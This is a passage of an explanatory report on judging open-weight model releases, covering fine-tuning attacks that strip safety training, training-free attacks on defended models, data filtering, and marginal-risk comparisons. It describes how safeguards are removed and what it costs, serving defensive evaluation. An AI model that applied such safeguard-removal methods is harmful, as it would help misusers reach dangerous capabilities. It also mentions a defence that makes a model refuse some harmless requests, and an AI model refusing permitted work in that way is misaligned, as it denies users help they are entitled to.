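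They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. For harmfulness, an automatic judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (fully useful). Capability was the model's average accuracy on four general tests.

Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 across the 72 runs, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, at the same stage of training as in the undefended model, so the defences often did little to delay it. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

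Some defences did better than this, as a few of the runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

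Vaccine failed outright, since the attack made the released model more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is a self-destruction defence, but the attack lowered the model's capability by only about 7 points, which would hardly deter an attacker. VAA, an anchoring defence, worked better. On Qwen3, the attacked model lost so much capability that it was close to guessing on multiple-choice questions.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success. It stayed below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But even before any attack, the defended model scored 0.425 in capability, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues tested only three passes and did not claim that the defense would survive a longer attack.

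Their study used only one seed per run, which matters given what Qi and colleagues found, although here a second seed could only have made the best attack stronger. All the models were small, the attack data came from one dataset, and the capability questions had already been used to help select some of the defences. Harmfulness rose in every run, but one of those rises was only 0.022, too small for an attacker to care about, so the comparison with the undefended models is better evidence.

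### Trying many attacks

Zloczower and colleagues deliberately varied only the length and learning rate of one attack, while *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared different attacks. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering, two of which were fine-tuning on harmless data. For each pair of model and attack, it searched 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by more than a tenth.

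That limit on lost ability makes the results more believable. Without it, the search sometimes selected models that had lost much of their general ability. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro while its harmfulness score was alarmingly high.

Even with the limit, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on the same 0 to 1 harmfulness scale after at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

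Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied them to three models of about 8 billion parameters. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 in harmfulness.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still left harmfulness at 0.82 or above. Defences of this kind may therefore be useful against accidents, such as a company weakening a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on its own mostly harmless data, but they do little against a deliberate attacker.

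Hossain and colleagues also studied mainly small models, but they attacked two larger ones that had no special defences. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under the same attack that brought the 8B version to 0.83, and Qwen3-32B reached about the same level as Qwen3-8B, so size alone evidently gives no protection.

A review by Stephen Casper and colleagues compared claims that safeguards survive fine-tuning with independent checks. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but at the time of the review outside testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

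### Attacks without training

All these defences are designed for an attacker who trains the model, but an attacker may not need to if the model already has the dangerous knowledge. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models defended by TAR and SEAM using two well-known methods that involve no training. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

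SEAM gave almost no protection. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two methods succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests across three tests. TAR gave more protection, with success rates of 26% to 62%. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. But ten settings chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full success rate on average, so the attack still takes little effort.

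*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

Kuo and colleagues propose adding a simulated version of the stronger training-free attack to the defence's training. Used alone on Llama 3.1 8B, the method cut that attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but made no difference to fine-tuning attacks. Combined with TAR, it cut the training-free attack's success rate to 67% and fine-tuning's from 77% without any defence to 43%. It can also make a model more cautious, as with a small Gemma model that went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them. Kuo and colleagues present it as a first step and say that no defence they tested closes the gap. Its weakness, like that of earlier defences, is that it defends against an attack its designers already had in mind.

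### A checklist for a claim of tamper resistance

Someone who has to judge such a claim can ask for five things.

- The budgets tested. The claim should state the number of steps, examples and seeds, the range of settings, and the worst result as well as the average. "Resistant to fine-tuning" without figures means very little.
- The whole curve. *TamperTest*, a framework for such tests, measures safety and ability throughout the fine-tuning run instead of only before and after it. If harmfulness is still climbing when the test stops, the final figure says more about the tester's patience than about the defence. Even a flat curve may mean only that one attack got stuck, so several different attacks should level off.
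- An undefended model under the same attack. A final harmfulness of 0.52 looks like partial protection until the undefended model turns out to reach 0.528.
- Capability alongside harmfulness, both at release and during the attack. The defended model should also face an undefended model that is equally weak to begin with. If the weaker model would be just as safe, the developer could have released that one and saved itself the trouble.
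- Attackers who adapt. The testers should know how the defence works, try to break it by any means open to someone with the weights, including means that need no training, and preferably not be the people who designed it.

None of the defences described here would meet all five criteria. VAA on Zephyr comes closest on the evidence so far, but it has been tested against only one kind of attack, with one seed, and a weaker model might have done as well.

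### A delay or a ceiling?

A safeguard can reduce the margin a developer needs either by limiting what outsiders can get from the weights or by delaying them. If it sets a limit, the developer can measure the distance from that limit to the threshold. If it only delays them, the model still has the ability, so the developer has to measure it with the safeguard removed.

At most, the evidence supports claims that safeguards delay an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and the delay is usually short. The longest attack that Zloczower and colleagues ran used 27,000 examples, counting repeats, of at most 512 tokens each, or under 14 million tokens in total. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations for an 8-billion-parameter model. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about two hours, which costs $6 at an assumed $3 an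 hour.

Suppose a much better defence made removing the safeguards 1,000 times as expensive. Removal would then cost $6,000, which might stop a lone misuser but not a professional team with $1 million. For a model 125 times as large, the same defence would raise the cost from about $750 to $750,000, which starts to be a significant expense even for the team. But this assumes that attackers can't find a cheaper method, which the results of Rosati and colleagues make doubtful, and that nobody publishes a version with the safeguards already removed.

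A delay is also less useful for a model than for a safe. Fifteen minutes can give the police time to respond to an alarm, but nobody interrupts someone who is working on a downloaded model.

A short-lived safeguard does have some value if existing models are about to catch up. Suppose that misusers could reach the threshold today with the released model, or in six months without it. A safeguard that holds for two weeks cuts their head start from six months to five and a half. Weeks or dollars of attacker effort are therefore the right units for a developer's claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning. The developer shouldn't lower the model's measured ability because of that claim unless the safeguard would withstand the full budget of the most capable actor likely to share the model once the safeguard is removed.

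A ceiling would require the weights to lack the dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker has to supply it. Some developers try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data.

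## Checking claims that dangerous knowledge was left out of training

If filtering has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, an attacker has to find text containing that knowledge and train the model on it. Safety training added later is easier to undo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports the view that such training is often only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

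Fine-tuning on harmless text had brought back much of the dangerous knowledge that TAR hid. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, and the models learned nothing dangerous from it. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal handling of dangerous topics.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered and attacked its models

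O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For the others, they removed text close to the knowledge needed for biological weapons, using two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A program searched the training data for these terms and passed every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was over 91%.
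2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it judged dangerous.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips and cost roughly $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour. The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, about 8% of the documents. This also removed a lot of harmless biology, but it let less dangerous material through.

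The usual multiple-choice test, WMDP, had to be fixed before use because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on it. They found no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

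O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been excluded, over about 10,000 steps. That is more than 20 times as many tokens as in the longest attack that Zloczower and colleagues ran on safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than models with any other defence tested, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data didn't help further, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

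The low absolute cost of the attack is less reassuring. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single run costs about $50 and that undoing the filter costs under $100, if the attacker already has suitable data. They treat the 10,000 steps as enough to restore what the filter removed, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models resisted an attack of that length. The difference matters little for a margin, because O'Brien and colleagues also say that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

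O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the larger obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, so they infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Part of that sum paid for the test questions, so it may overstate the cost of the training text. But truly dangerous material may be harder to collect than the harmless WMDP text that stands in for it. Filtering also leaves the developer with a collection of much of the text an attacker would want, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs.

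The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on standard WMDP, and they did not train any of the models to follow instructions. The study shows that filtering can keep facts out of a small model, but not how much it would limit a model that can plan and carry out a long task.

### Why halving the data did so little

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks at first like evidence against filtering. The company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous material, especially in biology, and cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. Wallace and colleagues removed both models' refusals in the same way and compared them. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict.

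Halving a dataset is very different from removing nearly all of it. Suppose a fact appears in 100 documents. Halving leaves about 50, which is plenty to learn from, while a filter that catches 99% of them leaves about one. If the fact appears in only ten documents, random halving has a 0.1% chance of removing every copy, and the filter has a 90% chance. Scores also tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If each doubling adds the same number of points, halving the data loses one doubling's worth of points, and removing 99% of it loses between six and seven doublings' worth.

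The comparison could also easily miss a small effect, because the two models may differ in other ways. *Deep Ignorance* is the better-controlled experiment because its models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much by putting biology data back into gpt-oss. That is plausible for the datasets that OpenAI halved, because the model had already learned from the other half. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the hazardous material that the filters removed, and we can't use o4-mini's scores to judge how much restoring that material would help attackers.

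Even a thorough filter misses some of the material it targets, and models can learn from small amounts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

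A developer's statement that it "filtered" its data means little without an estimate of how much relevant text got through. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

### What happens in larger models and in biological models

Three follow-ups from 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* but trained them at several sizes, which gives some idea of how the effect of filtering changes with size. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, removing whole documents worsened the model's prediction of medical text by the same amount as a 30-fold cut in training compute, and removing individual tokens within documents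 was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut. Both effects grew with model size.

On the scale used earlier for margins, these are 1.5 and 3.8 factors of ten, but they are for medical text rather than dangerous tasks, and for the model before anyone fine-tunes it. Restoring the knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after a leading unlearning method, and 13 times as many after token filtering. Document filtering did much worse here than in *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed whole documents. The two studies used different post-training defences and measures, so neither refutes the other, but a developer shouldn't assume the more favourable result.

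Developers usually can't afford to train a second, unfiltered copy of a large model to see what the filter achieved. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) steer what the model learns about each sensitive field into a separate module, which the developer can later delete. One training run then gives versions with and without the knowledge. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the gap between the model without the module and the full model was wider in larger models. However, their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that much more data or compute would partly restore the deleted knowledge.

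*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* notes that filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) from its training data, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how long this protection lasts in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of training made the models worse at predicting those proteins, with a greater effect in larger models, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, using less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. This cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $14 for one with 650 million and $47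 to $79 for the largest. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would pay little for data.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports similar weaknesses in genome models. In some cases the excluded knowledge came back quickly, and simple methods could extract some sensitive signals without retraining the model.

The findings seem to conflict on how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, so a smaller share could still mean more tokens, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount.

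For a large language model, the cost of the attack depends heavily on whether the number of training tokens must grow with model size. If the $50 attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model needed the same number of tokens for a model 100 times the size, it would cost $5,000. If the tokens had to grow in proportion, it would cost $500,000 and require about 30 billion tokens of relevant text, counting repeats, which an attacker might not be able to find. A professional team with $1 million could pay for the compute in either case.

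### Why cyber offence is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but works poorly for general tendencies. Removing toxic text, for example, has not reliably made models harder to misuse. Many biological details are precise and appear in only a small part of the data, and a model can be good at almost everything people want from it without knowing them.

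Some knowledge used in cyberattacks is equally specific, such as the details of a known flaw in one program. But finding and exploiting a new flaw mostly takes ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashes and using command-line tools. A filter that removed those skills would leave a model that can't program. Models also improve at such work through reinforcement learning, which filtering documents doesn't affect.

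The results for gpt-oss fit this account, since the model failed OpenAI's cyber tests mainly because it used time and tools poorly. Rathi and Radford's work shows a milder form of the same problem. When they filtered out medical content token by token, scores in the neighbouring field of biology fell slightly.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable fields, but the removable text was research papers, and general program code stayed in the main training data. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, which is weak evidence of whether it could break into a network. A direct test would remove all text about security, keep the rest of the code, and measure how far success on realistic attack exercises fell. Until someone shows a large drop that survives fine-tuning, a developer should set its cyber margin as if it had not filtered the training data.

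### Search tools can put the knowledge back

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences for open weights, but say its main gap is that a model can still use knowledge supplied in the prompt.

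O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find dangerous text with a search tool could also read it without a model. This is a good answer for experts but a weaker one for novices, whom the thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic concern, because novices may need the model to explain a paper and apply it to their own problem. The test was easy, since each abstract contained the answer. Someone facing a real task has to know what to look for and combine many sources, so a filtered model may do worse than an unfiltered one even with a browser. Filtering probably protects best when the knowledge is scattered across many documents or the useful documents are hard to obtain.

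A developer can measure how much protection filtering gives against users with web access by giving the filtered model and an unfiltered comparison model the same search tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a set of long biology tasks the filtered model scores 35% without tools and 57% with them, while the unfiltered model scores 60% and 65%. Filtering lowers the score by 25 points without tools but by only 8 with them. If fine-tuning on the excluded material then raises the filtered model's score to 63%, the developer should compare that score with the threshold when the likely misusers include a team that can afford the training or someone who downloads that team's version.

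Search tools added 22 points to the filtered model's score but only 5 to the unfiltered model's, because the filtered model lacked more of the knowledge that the tools could supply. A developer that uses an older, unfiltered model to estimate how much later scaffolds will add may therefore set the allowance for them too low for its filtered model.

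## Comparing the release with what is already available

Releasing a model could add very little danger if misusers can already download another model that gives them the same help, even if fine-tuning, scaffolds and search tools might together take the released model past the threshold. Developers can use this marginal-risk argument to justify a release whose margin would look too small on its own. But a developer who compares the release with the wrong models can use the same argument to excuse a bad release.

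### Where the argument comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the marginal-risk argument by comparing open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as web search. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same test depending on whether they make that comparison.

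Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for anyone assessing marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, the likely misusers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
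6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that the gaps leave those studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but don't make them wrong. A study that fails to show added risk also hasn't shown that there is none.

In one worked example, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for tools that find software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, defenders could run the same tools on their own code, and the provider of a closed model would struggle to tell the two groups apart. In another, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and the available defences were weak.

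Kapoor and colleagues state that the vulnerability result assumes defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but open-weight models can now get partway through a simulated attack on a company network, so anyone citing the result today would have to redo the analysis.

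NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, used the same approach in its 2024 report on open weights. Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security were among those who had urged it to consider marginal risk. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
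- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that are already public.

The first condition excludes any risk that open and closed models pose equally, however large it is. The third is there because a government can't recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models that nobody has released yet. NTIA warns against reading too much into these conditions. In its view, releasing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because other systems are equally unsafe.

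NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The Benton Institute's summary of the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, says that one thing to monitor was how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's concession that measuring marginal risk is "extremely difficult". Most research uses models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. A developer that fine-tunes its own model before release can get some of that evidence in time.

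Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models, but says it is complex to apply in practice. It also warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones. The idea of marginal risk is thus widely accepted, but few of the measurements it needs are available.

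### From a distance to a date

A capability margin measures how far a model is from the threshold, but assessing marginal risk also requires estimating when the release and other open models would cross it. In the earlier invented example, attackers could push a release with a margin of 1 across the threshold after 1.25 years. If other open models will cross it unaided after 0.8 years, the release doesn't bring the danger forward. If they will take two years, the same release brings the danger forward by nine months.

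The developer can also use the comparison to work out how long its margin has to last. With gains of 0.5 at release and another 0.4 per year afterwards, the margin must be at least 0.82 to last 0.8 years and at least 1.3 to last two years. A margin of 1 is therefore enough for 0.8 years but not for two.

A developer usually won't know when the others will cross, so it should work out the release's effect for each possible date and then average the effects. Suppose it thinks 0.8 years and two years are equally likely. The release has no effect if the others cross at 0.8 years, and brings the danger forward by 0.75 years if they cross at two. The expected effect is half of 0.75, or about 0.38 years. Using the average date of 1.4 years would give only 0.15 years, because it wrongly lets the early case cancel out part of the late one.

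Even if other models have already crossed the threshold, a new release can add risk by making the same ability cheaper to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares costs on cyber tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A misuser with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 attempts instead of one. Comparing only whether the ability exists somewhere would miss this added risk.

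### Closed models in the baseline

A closed model may be as capable as the new release but give misusers less help, because its provider still controls access. Suppose a closed model scores 70 on a dangerous task without its safeguards, misusers can get only 50 from it through the public service, and the new release scores 60 after fine-tuning. The release then adds 10 points to what misusers can already get, an increase that a comparison with the closed model's score of 70 would miss.

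Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. They describe that version as an upper bound on what attackers could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. It is a sensible reference for how dangerous gpt-oss might be. But outsiders could not use it, so a lower score for gpt-oss doesn't show that gpt-oss gives misusers nothing new.

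Closed models aren't fully protected either, as Kapoor and colleagues warn. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. That model is several generations old, and a provider can inspect the training data that customers upload or close the fine-tuning service. The fair baseline is the score that skilled testers get from a closed model with the access the public has and the same budget assumed for an attacker using the open-weight release.

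That score may also fall later if the provider tightens its safeguards, so a closed model that belongs in today's baseline may not belong in next year's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones, so the release can also make the closed models it is compared with less secure.

### Giving rival open models the same treatment

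If a developer runs worst-case fine-tuning only on its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the release looks worse by comparison. The error can be large. For example, a rival model that starts 1.3 below the threshold on the scale used above would cross it after two years if attackers can improve it as fast as the new release, by 0.5 at the start and 0.4 a year. A tester who leaves out the 0.5 would put the date at 3.25 years and conclude that the release brings the danger forward by two years instead of nine months.

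Wallace and colleagues partly corrected for this by including Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to be DeepSeek R1 with added browsing and perhaps further training. This product shows what one company achieved for its customers, which may be far from what a determined attacker could achieve in biology.

The opposite mistake is to compare a release that still refuses requests with rivals whose refusals the testers have bypassed. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so on that test alone it would have seemed to add nothing to what any rival already offered.

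A developer can rarely find worst-case scores for rival models in their published reports. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria for evaluations suited to open weights, and most met none. The developer will therefore usually have to fine-tune the two or three strongest rival models itself. It may be able to use a smaller budget for them, because any score it reaches is a lower bound on what misusers could already do. If the rivals match the release despite the smaller budget, the case for low marginal risk is strong.

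### What people would use instead

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may move risk around without reducing it. Countries and companies that can't get open models through normal channels may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools, and nobody can then audit what they do. In a survey he cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

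This evidence is about ordinary demand, and Gomes is arguing about policy for open models in general, so both have less bearing on whether one developer should publish one model. Developers already can't see what people do with models they download and run on their own machines, so another release doesn't make misusers more visible. But the argument does help set the baseline, because if misusers would switch to another open-weight model, the relevant measure is how much worse that model would serve them.

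The model most likely to substitute for a developer's release may also be unreleased. Suppose two companies have each trained a model past the threshold and everyone else is two years behind. Each company expects the other to publish, so each concludes that its own release makes no difference. Each is right if the other publishes, but together they bring the danger forward by two years. A developer can avoid this error by counting only models that are already public, or by giving another company's planned release no more weight than the probability that it would happen if the developer did not publish.

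### When each release becomes the next baseline

If each release is compared only with the last one, risk can build up in small steps. Suppose the best public model scores 50 on a dangerous task, the threshold is 75, and each new release adds 3 points. Every developer can truthfully call its own step small, but the ninth release scores 77 and crosses the threshold.

A stricter limit on the size of each step doesn't solve the problem. If developers could add only 1 point at a time, the 26th release would still cross the threshold. Developers would also have a reason to release more often, since two releases of 3 points pass a test that one release of 6 points might fail. The steps may come from different companies, so perhaps nobody feels responsible for the total increase.

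Tse and colleagues repeat the warning about compounding from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. That review would be easier if developers measured every release against the models that were public on one agreed date. The ninth release in the example would then show an increase of 27 points.

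The other remedy is an absolute limit, a level of danger at which the developer won't publish, whatever others have done. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a developer suspends or postpones a release that crosses a "red line", an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable. Without such a limit, the marginal test stops working as soon as one developer crosses the threshold, because any later model that adds no new ability or cost advantage passes.

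If many people already use an equally dangerous model, an absolute limit that blocks another one prevents little harm and deprives researchers and companies of a useful tool. This is a reason to use the marginal test alone, but doing so assumes that the existing model is equivalent in price, quality and ease of use, and that no developer will cite this release to justify the next. NTIA's warning about equally unsafe systems supports keeping both tests.

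In the running example, the developer could combine the two by requiring its margin to last until others are expected to cross the threshold or for a year, whichever is longer. The one-year minimum means the margin must be at least 0.9. A developer whose rivals will cross in 0.8 years then needs 0.9 instead of 0.82, and one whose rivals need two years still needs 1.3. Even if others have already crossed, the developer can't publish a model that attackers could push over the threshold within a year.

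Tse and colleagues also use the comparison to decide how closely to examine a release. They recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter measures for models well below them. This works as long as the best closed models are safe to publish. If those models are far beyond the threshold, a model well below them may be beyond it too, so the developer should compare its model with the threshold before choosing light testing.

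### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of when others will catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at about a year, using a 2025 index that combines 39 benchmarks. More recent tests by AISI and by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found shorter lags.

| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
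|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber abilities | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
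| CAISI, overall abilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI's short tasks were 70 exercises in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse-engineering programs, with five attempts at each. The simulated attack had 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks cyber skill or just loses track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders.

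AISI's earlier internal tests had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The drop from that range to 4 to 7 months is better evidence of a narrowing gap than the drop from one year, because the one-year figure came from a different kind of test. AISI did little to elicit the full capabilities of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Someone willing to fine-tune them for misuse might face a shorter lag.

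Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly places the model's capability near that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with lower reliability. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, though it often got through the early stages. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both cybersecurity and biology.

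SaferAI's other finding, that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks, matters mostly for the least skilled misusers. CAISI points out in its full report on GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway.

A developer judging the leading open-weight model has to leave that model out when measuring the lag behind closed models. The published lag of four months includes it, so it doesn't measure how far that release brings the danger forward. On AISI's short tasks, the best open-weight alternative to GLM-5.2 that AISI tested was DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched a closed model from November 2025. Without GLM-5.2, the lag in mid-June would have been nearly seven months instead of four.

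How much sooner GLM-5.2 made its capabilities openly available also depends on how soon another open-weight model would have matched it. Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July, got an average of six steps further than GLM-5.2 in a long simulated attack. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was only about six weeks ahead of the next open-weight release. Its developer could hardly have counted on that in June, and a higher score on one test doesn't show that Kimi K3 was better at everything a misuser might want.

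A comparison made against GLM-5.2 in June was badly out of date by the end of the summer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of developing working exploits. These results come from the model's developer, Z.ai, which had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of testing with selected security partners.

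GLM-5.3 also shows why a single lag figure can mislead. A model can match closed models on a narrow skill and still be months behind on long attacks, and the threshold may depend on either. Past lags also don't predict how fast open-weight models will follow a sudden jump. AISI saw some of the largest gains it has measured in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its results don't show whether open-weight models will make the same gains. If open-weight models take longer to do so than in the past, a release that did make those gains would bring the danger forward by more than four to seven months.

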